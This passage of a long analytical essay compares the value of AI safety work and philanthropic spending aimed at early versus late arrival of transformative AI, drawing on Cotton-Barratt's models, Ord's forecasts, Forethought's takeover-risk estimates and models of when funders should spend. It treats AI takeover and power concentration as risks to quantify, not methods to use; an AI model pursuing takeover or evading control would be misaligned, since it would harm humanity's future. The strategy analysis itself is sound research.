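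The inputs are even less certain than the choice of model. Combining the lowest guesses in the direct-work model gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. Neither combination may match any one person's views, but Cotton-Barratt found that replacing one person's estimates with another's could turn a definite preference for work aimed at early AI into one for work aimed at late AI. Despite this uncertainty, the two kinds of work were probably of similar value, with neither better by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity in one would often beat a typical opportunity in the other.

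### The same models with 2026 forecasts

Forecasts now put transformative AI much sooner than they did in 2015. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives about a 1 in 5 chance that it arrives within five years. If everything after that counts as "later", the ratio of the probability of "soon" to that of "later" is 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. This is close to the 2015 ratio of 0.22, but "soon" then meant within twenty years.

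One commenter on Ord's essay thinks most people should concentrate on early AI. The commenter gives a roughly 50% chance that AI research and development will be fully automated within five years, and perhaps 25% within two and a half. The five-year estimate makes the ratio 1, as does Legg's 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, reported by The Decoder.

The table uses these ratios and leaves every other input at its 2015 median. A result above 1 favours work on early AI.

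| Forecast | Probability ratio | Direct-work model | Growth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median guess in 2015, soon = 20 years | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Ord, soon = 5 years | 0.25 | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| The commenter, soon = 5 years | 1 | 15 | 3 |
| Legg, soon = by 2028 | 1 | 15 | 3 |

The models still disagree under Ord's forecast, but both favour early AI under the others. However, the rows are for different kinds of AI. Legg expects full AGI some years after minimal AGI, and his ratio is much lower if safety work only has to be finished by the time of full AGI. The 2015 model also left out the possibility that AI takes more than 70 years. Ord gives about a one-in-ten chance that AI is more than a century away, and leaving that out would raise his ratio to 0.29.

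The other inputs need updating too, since they came from people comparing the next 20 years with the 50 after them. Total effort can be roughly recalculated. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the number of full-time-equivalent technical safety workers grows by 21% a year. If that rate holds, the total work ever done also grows by 21% a year and takes about twelve years to increase tenfold. Between 2028 and Ord's median year of 2038, it would grow 6.7-fold. Using 6.7 instead of 10 lowers the direct-work result for Ord's forecast from 3.75 to 2.5. If governments join in on a large scale in the 2030s, the factor could be far greater than ten.

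Relevance has probably shifted towards early AI, since today's models may resemble the first AGI.

The balance of past effort may have reversed since 2015, when the researchers thought more work had gone into late AI. By 2026, Ord says, there are many more pleas for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones. If, for illustration, twice as much work has now gone into early AI as into late AI, the growth model with Ord's forecast gives 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, so growing the field for late AI is eight times as valuable as growing it for early AI. Even Legg's 50% gives 0.5, which makes it twice as valuable. If nearly everyone else is preparing for the next few years, recruiting people to prepare for the 2040s could therefore be a better choice now than in 2015, even though AI seems much closer.

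### Is early AI still neglected?

One reason early AI gets less work is that there is less time to prepare for it. Suppose there are a constant 1,000 safety researchers, and AGI is equally likely to arrive in five years or in fifteen. If they split their time evenly between the two cases for the first five years, the early case gets 2,500 person-years. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, they all turn to the late case, which ends up with 12,500 person-years, five times as much. Even if they all spend the first five years on the early case, the late case still gets twice as much work. Most research on late AI can wait five years to start, though projects that need the full fifteen years can't.

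People might also avoid the early case because they don't want to look foolish, as Cotton-Barratt suspected in 2015. Suppose someone correctly gives early AI a 1% chance and spends twenty years preparing for it. It almost certainly won't come, and once people understand AI better, they will often think the chance was close to zero all along. Few people want to spend a career on something that will probably look like a waste. Cotton-Barratt also saw an opposite bias, since people like problems to be close and concrete, but thought that fear of embarrassment was probably stronger.

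There is much less reason for that fear when leading forecasters give early AI a 20% or 50% chance. Ord thinks that governments, academics and civil society still do too little to prepare for early AI, but that people already working on the transition to advanced AI hedge strongly against early arrival and may even be betting on it. If he is right, the world as a whole neglects early AI, though perhaps many people in the safety community already work on it. This matters for the models because x is the amount of relevant work, whoever does it. An official who persuades a finance ministry to plan for AGI in 2029 may be adding to little existing work, probably less than someone writing another proposal for monitoring language models would be.

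Another commenter on Ord's essay disagreed with his description of the community, having seen almost no research on how to solve problems other than alignment if AI came soon. Researchers studying how to share the wealth AI creates, for instance, might recommend institutions that take fifteen years to build. Nearly all the people working on such a problem could then be preparing for late AI without having decided to. So whether early or late AI is neglected has to be judged separately for each problem, rather than from a headcount of the whole safety field.

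Ord expects AI safety and governance to become less neglected, which makes direct work in these areas more valuable now. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the chance that a slow project finishes too late. Someone comparing two years of direct research with a five-year institutional project should therefore consider both the one-in-five risk of missing the deadline and the possibility that the research might be worth several times as much now as in five years, when many more people will be able to do it.

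### How good is the future that the work protects?

Preventing an AI takeover does more good if the future without a takeover would be a good one. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) adds this to the comparison. It considers three dates for the full automation of AI research and development: the end of 2027, of 2035 and of 2045. For work against takeover,

impact = reduction in the probability of takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover

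On the note's scale, a future after an AI takeover is worth 0 and the best achievable future is worth 1. If the future without a takeover would be worth 0.2, lowering takeover risk by one percentage point adds 0.002 in expected value. The same reduction adds twice as much if that future would be worth 0.4.

The two authors, Mia and Will, each estimated the value of the future for all three dates. They assumed that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best possible. They considered four ways of missing such a future and multiplied together the chances of avoiding each one. Each cell gives Mia's estimate first, then Will's.

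| Given no AI takeover, the chance that... | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| no other catastrophe, such as war or a pandemic, ruins the future | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| enough people with good enough values have power | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| they reflect well and can cooperate with people who hold other values | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
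| **Value of the future** | **0.21 / 0.044** | **0.27 / 0.068** | **0.14 / 0.043** |

Each percentage assumes that the failures in the rows above it have not happened. "Good enough values" means values that would lead to the best ones after enough careful thought. Will is much more pessimistic than Mia about this, which is the main reason his totals are so much lower. But only the ratios between dates matter for timing, and the two are closer on those. Mia's figure for 2035 is 29% higher than her figure for 2027, and Will's is 54% higher.

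These percentages are break-even margins. Suppose a researcher could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point if AI research is automated in 2035. She would have more leverage in the 2027 case if she could reduce the risk there by more than 1.29 points using Mia's numbers, or more than 1.54 using Will's. She then has to multiply her leverage in each case by the probability of that date. Forethought deliberately leaves these probabilities out.

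Mia explains why the middle date has the lowest risk in the first row. If automation comes in 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that would let it dominate every rival. In that case she puts the risk that a small group seizes power at 22%, partly because fast progress leaves little time to stop a coup. She gives China a 10% chance of such an advantage, with a 50% risk of extreme concentration of power. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%. If automation comes in 2035, the American coup risk falls to 10% but China's chance of dominance rises to 30%, and the total is about 20%. If it comes in 2045, China's chance is 50% and the total rises again.

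The judgement about China therefore does a lot to lower the value of late arrival. If Mia had given China the same risk of concentrated power as the United States at each date, and changed nothing else, her values would be about 0.22, 0.31 and 0.20. The year 2035 would still be best, but 2045 would be nearly level with 2027. (China also influences the estimates for values and reflection, so removing it from those would probably raise 2045 further.)

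The figure of 0.14 for 2045 seems to be a slip or an unexplained adjustment, because Mia's four percentages multiply to 0.16. With 0.14, someone would prefer to work on the 2045 case only if they could reduce takeover risk by 93% more there than in the 2035 case. With 0.16, the threshold is about 75%, and with Will's numbers it is 58%.

The authors describe many of the inputs as guesses they can't fully explain, and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. They began by expecting the future to be better in the later scenarios, because early arrival seemed so chaotic, but changed their minds partly when they saw how much China's growing influence mattered. Mia and Will both rank 2035 highest, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they discussed the question together and Will credits Mia with one of the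 arguments he used. Forethought's more lasting contribution is the method of multiplying the reduction in takeover risk by the value of the future it protects, since comparing dates by risk reduction alone assumes that those futures are equally good.

The margins are small compared with the uncertainty in Cotton-Barratt's models. Dividing the results for Ord's forecast by 1.29 or 1.54 lowers the direct-work result from 3.75 to 2.9 or 2.4, and the growth result from 0.75 to 0.58 or 0.49. The dates don't match exactly, but the correction would have to be several times larger to reverse the direct-work result, which favors early AI.

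### Different answers for researchers and funders

Forethought thinks that efforts to prevent AI takeover have the most leverage in scenarios where AI research is automated within two to ten years. Within that range, people who already know the field and can do direct work should focus on the earlier dates, while funders should focus on the later ones.

Skilled people are likely to be scarcer than money if AI comes soon. The safety community would be rich in 2027, largely through its investments in AI companies, but would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two because new organisations need to hire and train staff. Experienced researchers can start work at once, so the authors think they could plausibly reduce risk by 30 to 50% more in the 2027 case, which would exceed the break-even margin.

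A funder who has until 2035 can increase her grants gradually, and may also be able to hire AI workers. Once an AI can do a safety researcher's job under reliable control, she can pay for thousands of equally skilled copies without having to recruit. Forethought expects funders to have longer to do this if AI arrives later, because it thinks progress after automation would then be slower.

Resources can also grow in the meantime. Forethought notes that the effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25% a year. At those rates, it would be two to six times as large after eight years. According to the growth model, this helps only if the resources grow as fast as everyone else's spending on the problem. For example, a fund that triples while governments multiply their budgets by twenty loses most of its share of total spending. If AI arrives late, Forethought expects governments and other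 philanthropists to spend much more and to understand the problem better, so the larger fund may have fewer excellent opportunities.

The note reaches a different conclusion about work that makes the future better without reducing takeover risk, such as preventing AI-assisted coups or helping society to reason well. Here

impact = improvement in the future if there is no takeover × probability of no takeover

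Efforts to improve the future are wasted if AI takes over anyway. Forethought thinks takeover is less likely if AI arrives late, because safety research will have had more time to advance and institutions will have had more warning. It therefore tentatively recommends that people working to improve the future plan for AI arriving around 2045. The best argument for planning for earlier dates is that the present way of building AI may be unusually safe. Today's models learn from human writing and so acquire a deep understanding of human values, whereas a later design might begin by learning to win strategy games. Forethought is also unsure how much anyone could improve the future if AI arrives late. Safety researchers have close ties to the leading AI companies, but they might have little influence over a government project in the 2040s, especially a Chinese one.

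The commenter who favours concentrating on early AI thought this was the best counterargument, but doubted that so much work should aim at improving the future or that such work has more leverage if AI arrives late.

### Predictable is not the same as changeable

Preparing for AI that arrives soon is easier because its circumstances are easier to predict. If automation happens in 2027, Forethought thinks one of today's leading American companies will very likely achieve it, the rapid progress that follows will probably come mostly from software, and there will be no binding international agreement on such AI. Someone can write a detailed plan for that situation, naming the companies and using techniques that already exist. For 2045, however, Forethought thinks China and the United States are about equally likely to be in the lead.

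Even the world of 2035 is hard to predict. Ord points out that 2035 falls in the third American presidential term, counting the current one. By then, a burst bubble may have ruined today's leading AI companies. Export controls may have pushed China into building a better chip industry, and China may have invaded Taiwan, cutting the West off from its biggest source of chips. AI might have caused double-digit unemployment, making voters willing to support rules that no legislature would pass today. Work that depends on who runs a particular company or department in 2026 is unlikely to be worth much in such a world.

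This is a reason to raise the relevance ratio in Cotton-Barratt's direct-work model, but a large increase needs a strong argument. The researchers asked in 2015 put the ratio between 0.5 and 3, and one of them evidently thought that current work was more relevant to late AI. For example, a test for whether an AI deceives its users might stay useful through several changes of design. The commenter who favours aiming at early AI adds that such work usually transfers well to late AI, and that work aimed at late AI tends to transfer less well to early AI. Forethought points out that direct work for the early case also builds a community of researchers who can take up other problems if AI is late.

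People may be able to predict a situation without being able to do much about it. Knowing who will hold office in 2027 doesn't help if they won't listen. Delaney argues in *What timelines to act on* that anyone who believes the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to adopt AI safety regulation has a reason to plan for later dates. So a legislative campaign might do best to aim at AI arriving in the 2030s, even if technical research should aim at AI arriving in the next three years.

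### Should pessimists work on the cases where success is possible?

Delaney describes an argument called "playing to your outs" for people who expect AI to end in disaster, particularly if it comes soon. In poker, a player's outs are the cards that would still let her win, and a player who is behind should play as if one of them will come. By the same reasoning, if humanity can survive only with plenty of time, safety workers should prepare for late AI, because their work can't prevent disaster when AI comes soon.

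Delaney links this to a logistic success curve, which is S-shaped and can replace the logarithm in Cotton-Barratt's models. When success is very unlikely, a little more work hardly helps. It helps most when success and failure are about equally likely, and hardly at all when success is nearly certain. If the curve is logistic in the logarithm of effort, an extra unit of work is worth an amount proportional to

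P × (1 − P) ÷ x

where P is the chance of success without it and x is again the total effort.

A hypothetical pessimist might give safety work a 2% chance of success if AGI comes in 2028 and a 30% chance if it comes in 2038. P × (1 − P) is then about 0.02 in the early case and 0.21 in the late one, which favors work aimed at late AI by a factor of nearly 11. Work aimed at early AI has an advantage of 6.7 from neglect, using the 21% growth rate, and 1.5 from relevance, or about 10 in total. These factors almost cancel out, so the result depends mainly on the probability of each date. With Ord's odds of one to four for early versus late AI, work aimed at late AI is about four times as valuable for the pessimist.

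An optimist might accept the same forecasts of AI progress but put the chance of success at 60% in 2028 and 95% in 2038. P × (1 − P) is then 0.24 for early AI and about 0.05 for late AI. Late AI will probably go well without her work, so most of the avoidable danger comes from early AI. With the same figures for neglect, relevance and probability, work on early AI is almost 13 times as valuable as work on late AI. Two people who agree about when AGI will arrive can therefore reasonably prepare for different dates because they disagree about how hard it is to make safe.

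The commenter who favours aiming at early AI reasons much as the optimist does, expecting early arrival to be riskier and most kinds of work to have more leverage in riskier worlds. That holds only while the danger isn't overwhelming. On the logistic curve, raising the risk of failure from 10% to 50% makes an extra unit of work almost three times as valuable, but raising it from 50% to 98% makes it less than a tenth as valuable.

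"Playing to your outs" also goes wrong if people prepare for whichever date is most common among the futures that turn out well. Suppose success is 99.9% certain if AGI comes after 2045 and 50% likely if it comes before. Most of the good futures might then have late AGI, but an extra researcher could do almost nothing to raise the chance of success if AGI comes late. The rule works in poker because the player's decision affects whether she wins when the right card comes.

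## How should people and money be spread when the date is unknown?

A single researcher can plan for the arrival date for which her work would do the most good, but if thousands of researchers all planned for the same date, they would soon use up the best projects. A foundation also has to decide how much money to spend this year and how much to keep.

### Planning on a wide range of dates

In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought, Ord argues that people should plan for a wide range of dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines. His first reason is that well-informed people disagree. Anyone confident in a narrow range must believe that most equally well-informed people are wrong, though she should expect to be the one who is wrong in about half of such disagreements. His second reason is that experts' own forecasts are wide. Surveys in 2022 and 2023 asked thousands of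 AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answers had 80% intervals running from years to centuries.

The argument from disagreement is weaker for people who have good reason to trust their own evidence. For example, the commenter on the essay who favours concentrating on early AI thinks their forecast would change little if they deferred to other experts.

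Even a forecast of early arrival can be too uncertain to plan around a single date. Kokotajlo's forecast implies a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. The next term is the most likely, but a plan that works only if AI arrives then would have a 65% chance of failing.

Ord warns officials against two mistakes when experts disagree about the date. One is to believe whichever date is convenient, like a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait for the experts to agree, which they probably won't do until human-level AI is so close that only crude emergency measures are left.

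Ord's example of a slow project is a book. He thinks a book takes about five years to have a real effect, counting the planning, the contract, the writing, the publisher's delay and at least a year for its ideas to spread. On his forecast, the book has a 1 in 5 chance of coming too late, so its expected value is 80% of what it would be without that risk. The book is still the better choice if, without that risk, it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as a project that takes effect at once. Someone who puts the chance of it coming too late at 50% would need it to do more than twice as much good.

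The 80% is a little too high, because a book's influence builds up over time. Suppose it builds up evenly from 2031 to 2038, Ord's median year. On his forecast, there is a 50% chance that AI arrives after 2038, in which case the book has its full effect. There is a 30% chance that AI arrives between 2031 and 2038, in which case the book has half its effect on average. Together, these mean the book keeps 65% of its expected value. That loss is still modest compared with the difference between someone's best project and her second best, which Ord thinks is often severalfold.

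Ord's own career supplies examples. He hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared AGI was too close, and he now often meets people who work on these risks because they read it. Giving What We Can, which he and the philosopher William MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income, has more than 10,000 members. Both examples are successes chosen in hindsight, and both had time to succeed because AGI did not arrive first.

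Ord distinguishes hedging against early AI from betting on it. Hedging means giving the early case somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. Betting means acting as though AI will come early. To take invented numbers, if the chance of early AI is 20%, a community that devotes 35% of its work to that case might be hedging, while one that devotes 90% is probably betting. Ord suspects that specialists in AI risk have begun to bet, even though the wider world hedges too little. His evidence is mainly the number of pleas for work on very short timelines, and he admits that it is hard to know what everyone is working on. People also tend to plead for work they think is missing, so the number of pleas may not show how much of that work is being done.

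### Can work on late AI wait?

A community may spend most of its effort preparing for early AGI without thinking that early AGI is likely. Work that helps with AGI in 2029 has to be done before then, whereas much of the work for AGI in 2045 can wait until the 2030s, when people will know more about what they are dealing with. Researchers who prepare for 2029 can turn to the later case if AGI hasn't come by then, but those who start with the later case will have missed their chance to prepare if it does come in 2029.

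This reasoning suits work that many people can do quickly and in parallel, such as testing a monitoring method on the latest models. It fails for work that must be done in a long sequence of steps. An institute founded in 2035 can't have a ten-year record of reliable advice by 2040, however much money it has. Some international agreements may be possible only after a series of smaller ones. A movement that grows by recruiting can't make up the lost years at the end.

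There may also never be a clear moment to switch to slow projects. Ord gives a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 50% by 2038. If it hasn't arrived by 2031, and nothing else has changed his mind, the chance that it arrives in the next five years is about 27%, compared with 20% for the five years from 2026 (assuming the probability is spread evenly between 2031 and 2038). Anyone who put off slow projects in 2026 because AI might come within five years would have at least as good a reason to put them off again in 2031, and the projects would never start.

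The solution is to sort projects for late AI by the minimum time they need. A new academic field that needs fifteen years to develop must start now to help with AI that arrives in the early 2040s, even if most people work on something more urgent.

### The same forecast, different jobs

People who agree about the odds should still often prepare for different dates, because some would be more useful if AI comes early and others if it comes late. Suppose two people both give early AI a 30% chance and late AI 70%. One works on safety at a leading AI company and could do 10 units of good if AI comes early but only 3 if it comes late, when the company may no longer matter. The other is a first-year student who could do 1 unit of good if AI comes early and 6 if it comes late, after a decade of training and promotion.

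The employee's expected contribution is 3 if she prepares for early AI (0.3 × 10) and 2.1 if she prepares for late AI. The student's is 0.3 for early AI and 4.2 for late AI. If the employee prepares for early AI and the student for late AI, their combined expected contribution is 7.2. If both split their time equally between the two because they are unsure of the date, it is 4.8. A community can prepare for the whole range of dates without every member doing so, and someone who splits a career between two plans may never get good at either.

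A person's position matters as well as their seniority. An official responsible for AI policy may lose her influence at the next election, so she has reason to use it on the near term even if she expects AGI in 2040. Someone building a research community in a country that is far behind in AI can contribute little before 2030 but possibly a great deal afterwards. Ord addresses his advice on this to funders, career advisers and movement builders, because they can see more of the portfolio and steer people towards the gaps.

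Specialists can undermine each other's work, however. A public warning that AI will transform the world by a certain year helps to rouse people if it is right. If the year passes without that change, audiences may dismiss everyone who worries about AI, including those preparing for later dates. Ord expects some of this in 2027, since many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a firm prediction when it was meant as an illustration. He thinks people who take late AI seriously should be less willing to make claims that would discredit them in a slower world, or to compromise their values to please current company and government leaders.

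### Spend now or save?

Money is easier to move between dates than people are, because an investor can hold it until it is needed and have more of it by then. A "patient philanthropist" saves for this reason. Against this, AGI may arrive before she has spent the money. In the simplest case, where a dollar does equal good whenever she spends it in time and none if AGI comes first,

value of waiting = growth of the investment × chance that the money is still in time

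where spending the money today has a value of 1. The table applies this to a wait of five years.

| Growth of the investment | 20% chance of being too late | 50% chance of being too late |
|---|---|---|
| 7% a year | 1.12 | 0.70 |
| 20% a year | 1.99 | 1.24 |
| Tenfold in five years | 8.0 | 5.0 |

At a 7% annual return, a donor with Ord's forecast gains slightly by waiting, while one who expects AI sooner should spend immediately. At higher returns, both should wait. But the formula treats the decision as all or nothing, and leaves out that a donor who spends heavily in one year runs out of the best projects. It also assumes that money stops being useful when AGI arrives. Two models from the early 2020s addressed these points and led to different conclusions.

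### Two older models of spending

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety, about $4 billion. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over the people developing AI. The rest grows at 20% a year at first and eventually at 8.5%. Research and influence together make up "preparedness", and the chance that AGI goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness when it arrives. A program searches for the spending plan with the best chance of success across all arrival dates.

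Cook estimated the model's around 40 inputs after "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". Several of them make saving up for a late burst of spending less worthwhile. Doubling a year's research spending yields only 1.23 times as much research. At that rate, $100 million a year for ten years buys about five times as much research as $1 billion in the tenth year. Influence is even harder to time, because it loses half its value in about 2.8 years if bought early, and waiting eventually raises its cost to fifty times what it was in 2015.

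These are the average shares of its capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030:

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5 to 6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of the money they have set aside for AI risk each year, and estimated that funders were spending at most 3%. Open Philanthropy, for instance, spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021, under 3% of what Cook and Corlouer assumed it had set aside.

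A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is near but slower spending if it is far off. The S-shaped curve probably explains this, because a funder with decades does better to save until she can afford enough preparedness to reach the steep part, while a funder with eight years can't wait. The spending rate also matters most when time is short. Compared with spending a steady 4% a year, the best plan scores 39% higher for a problem of medium difficulty with a median AGI date of 2030, but less than 2% higher for a hard problem with a median of 2050.

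The highest spending rates depend on treating the inputs as known. A month later, Cook let nearly all of them vary at random and looked for a plan that did well across the whole range. The best constant rate was then 4 to 6% a year, and the best plan that changed rate once was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. One reader of the original found errors that seemed large enough to make its numbers unreliable. The reader also pointed out that the best plan for a funder who controls only part of the money depends on what the other funders do.

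Michael Dickens's *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a simpler model from the same period. A group of donors decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research, without knowing how much research is needed or when AGI will come. With a median date of around 2050, the best spending rate peaks at 3% a year. With a median a century away, the best rate is zero for fifty years and then about 1%. Even with a median only ten years away, it is just 5% a year in the first decade, and 1 to 2% after that if AGI still hasn't arrived.

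The donors in Dickens's model hold back from spending mainly because their money is still valuable after AGI. If humanity survives, they can spend whatever is left on other good things. The value of that money rises with its logarithm, so halving the fund loses as much value when it is small as when it is large, and the donors never spend all of it on safety. The funder in Cook and Corlouer's model cares only about whether AGI goes well, so money left over at the end is wasted. Dickens tried that assumption in an earlier draft, and the donors spent far more each decade, in some conditions everything they had. The models also differ on how fast money turns into research. Dickens assumes that donors can buy any amount of research instantly, which removes the penalty for waiting and then spending a lot at once.

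Cook and Corlouer's second model covers capacity-building. It has a stock of skills, people and trust that grows by itself, at first by 40% a year, and that the community can use up on direct work. If the median date for AGI is 2030, the best plan in the model is to use 5 to 10% of this capacity a year. If the median is 2040 or 2050, the best plan is to use no more than about 3%. Dickens also adapted a model to capacity-building, and tried a case in which the field had 1% of the labour it would need and capacity-building returned 20% a year. The best plan in that case was to do only capacity-building until 2050, the median date for AGI. A community following that plan would do no direct work in the half of possible futures where AGI arrives before then. This makes sense only if so small a field would have failed in those futures anyway.

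The 2022 inputs are now badly out of date. Cook and Corlouer counted about $32 billion in the effective altruism community, but $17 billion of that was the fortune of the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried, which disappeared the following month when his exchange, FTX, collapsed.

### How fast should AI money go to work?

In the column for a median of 2030, which is the closest to many of today's forecasts, the recommended spending rate is 25 to 35% a year. Actual spending is far lower. Before the AI company Anthropic went public in November 2026, one person roughly estimated that almost $100 billion was available for AI safety, mostly from people connected with the company, and that safety organisations spent about $1 billion a year. Another person estimated the available money at $40 billion. Those figures imply a spending rate of 1 to 2.5% a year. The rate was this low largely because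 the owners could not yet sell their shares.

Funders who can spend are spending faster. Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion across all its causes in 2026, and by September it had spent more than twice as much as in the whole of 2025, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The $40 billion in the title is what all the new AI philanthropy would amount to each year if donors spent 10% of their assets annually. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July 2026 public discussion, Coefficient's chief executive Alexander Berger called that rate "not a crazy assumption". The political theorist Rob Reich replied that in earlier waves of new wealth, even the rich gave only 1 or 1.5% a year. American law requires private foundations to pay out just 5% a year, and sets no minimum for donor-advised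 funds, accounts that give donors their tax deduction before the money reaches any charity. But Reich thought that people who expect AGI within ten or twenty years should give much faster, since a world of abundance may have fewer causes that need their money.

MacAskill draws the opposite conclusion in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast conversation with his colleague Tom Davidson. The intelligence explosion is the burst of progress they expect once AI can do AI research. MacAskill thinks a donor who anticipates it could plausibly multiply her money 10 to 100 times by investing well. She could then pay for AI workers to develop defences against pandemics or to study how AI systems work internally. On this view, donors should spend most of their money during the explosion rather than treat AGI as a deadline for spending.

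Cook and Corlouer had guessed the opposite, that extra money would buy little research just before AGI. One version of their model has a final half-year in which everyone knows AGI is coming. Doubling research spending in those months yields only 3.5% more research, because they expected a few people inside secure labs to do all the useful work. If MacAskill is right that money will buy thousands of capable AI researchers, that estimate is far too low, and the model also underestimates the gains from saving. But MacAskill worries that giving money away well may require years of learning from experience, which more AI workers can't shorten. He also thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

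A draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give 5% of her present budget before the end of 2029. In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026), written for the funding platform Manifund, Carol N puts the figure at 30 to 50%. If the giving is spread evenly from August 2026, when the reply appeared, MacAskill's figure works out to 1.5% of the budget a year and Carol N's to 9 to 15%.

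Carol N's main objection is that other donors own AI shares too. Suppose a donor could give $1 billion this year and provide half of all philanthropic funding. Others will soon be able to give $100 billion a year. If she waits until her money has grown tenfold, theirs will have grown tenfold too, to $1 trillion a year, and her $10 billion will be 1% of the total. In the table above, a tenfold return made waiting worth 5 or 8 times as much as giving now. If a dollar's value falls in proportion to total funding, a tenfold rise in everyone else's money reduces those figures to 0.5 or 0.8, even before counting new donors.

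However, a small total this year is a reason to give this year only if the opportunities will expire. If a project that lacks funding in 2026 would do as much good in 2028, the new donors can pay for it then. *We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that many opportunities will expire. Organisations need years to earn the trust of officials, new founders need time to get oriented, and whoever first defines the terms of a political debate gets an advantage that later money can't easily buy. Big new funders will also at first choose mostly among existing organisations, so small grants now can determine which organisations get large ones later. The writer works in communications, policy and field-building, fields that would receive much of this early money. The writer claims high confidence in the need for speed but less in the amounts.

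MacAskill accepts part of this. He thinks spending that lets a donor give more, and more effectively, during the explosion will often be the best option. The disagreement is over how much money such projects can absorb. He suggests hundreds of millions of dollars a year, while Carol N points to the $20 billion spent on the 2026 American elections. That comparison probably overstates the room for more giving. According to the LessWrong post, a donor can give a candidate only $7,000 directly, and most of the money for AI safety is tax-deductible, which limits its use for lobbying.

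When to spend also depends on what the money is for. In a comment under Carol N's post, one reader quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks people who expect an intelligence explosion should spend their philanthropic money as fast as possible. He argues that by the time it arrives, humanity will either have lost already or be winning with plenty of funding, and that investing in AI companies in the meantime may speed up the danger. Carol N replied that MacAskill is less focused on survival because he thinks futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in value. A donor who wants to prevent a takeover needs to spend before it can happen, while one who wants to improve what follows can more reasonably wait to see what is being decided.

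### When the savings are AI shares

Anthropic's stock market debut valued it at $1.5 trillion, and its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders' pledge is "voluntary, revocable" (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), and its value will depend on the share price. Someone who saves for years before giving may also change her mind. As one safeguard, MacAskill and Davidson discuss handing the money irrevocably to an independent foundation bound by a written constitution.

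Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that many Anthropic employees seem to think the company is still undervalued, which gives them a reason to keep their shares. But AI shares are an awkward way to save for AGI when its date is unknown, because they do best if it comes soon, when there is least time to spend the proceeds. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* points out that if AGI comes late, a crash is more likely, or rivals may overtake today's leaders.

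Suppose a foundation has $1 billion in AI shares, which will rise tenfold if AGI arrives in 2029 and lose 80% of their value if progress stalls. If it keeps them all, it will have either $10 billion for a year or two of hurried grants or $200 million for the decades after a crash. If it sells half now and keeps the cash, it will have $5.5 billion in the first case and $600 million in the second. The cash would be especially useful after a crash because most other donors would have lost their money at the same time. A foundation that wants to train researchers for the 2040s therefore has good reason to sell some of its shares, even if it expects them to rise.

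Donors who can't sell yet can still act early. *We need unhobbled donors* suggests borrowing against future gifts, or asking a donor who has cash to give to AI safety now in exchange for a promise to support that donor's favourite cause later. *Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately* recommends giving soon, before other donors have funded most of the best opportunities, though its writer once suggested saving money to donate later. It also advises people to found or join an organisation that can use the new funds rather than choose a career for the money they could donate.

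## Why might AI that arrives later arrive more suddenly?

If human-level AI arrives later, takeoff could be faster, leaving people less time to react once it exists. Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, and Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute argued this in a talk at a Munich conference in October 2010.

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, started from a forecast that several prominent AI researchers had published. In their summary of it, cheap computers would surpass the processing power of the human brain within several decades, and the software would probably follow within another two decades, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. Critics usually attacked the step from hardware to software, because people could have fast enough computers without knowing how to write the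 software. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would happen if the critics were right and the software came much later than the hardware.

### The argument in steps

Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post from the day after the talk, explains the reasoning. ("Singularity" here means runaway growth in machine intelligence.) It comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

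1. The more fast hardware an AI has, the more intellectual work it can do, because it can think faster, think better or run as more copies.
2. Hardware keeps improving even if nobody knows how to write human-level AI.
3. If hardware is the last thing missing, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the hardware its makers can afford. They can't run many more copies until hardware improves.
4. If software is the last thing missing, hardware will have improved well past the necessary level by the time someone writes it. Many copies, or a much faster or larger version, can run immediately.
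5. AI comes early if the software is easy to write and late if it is hard.
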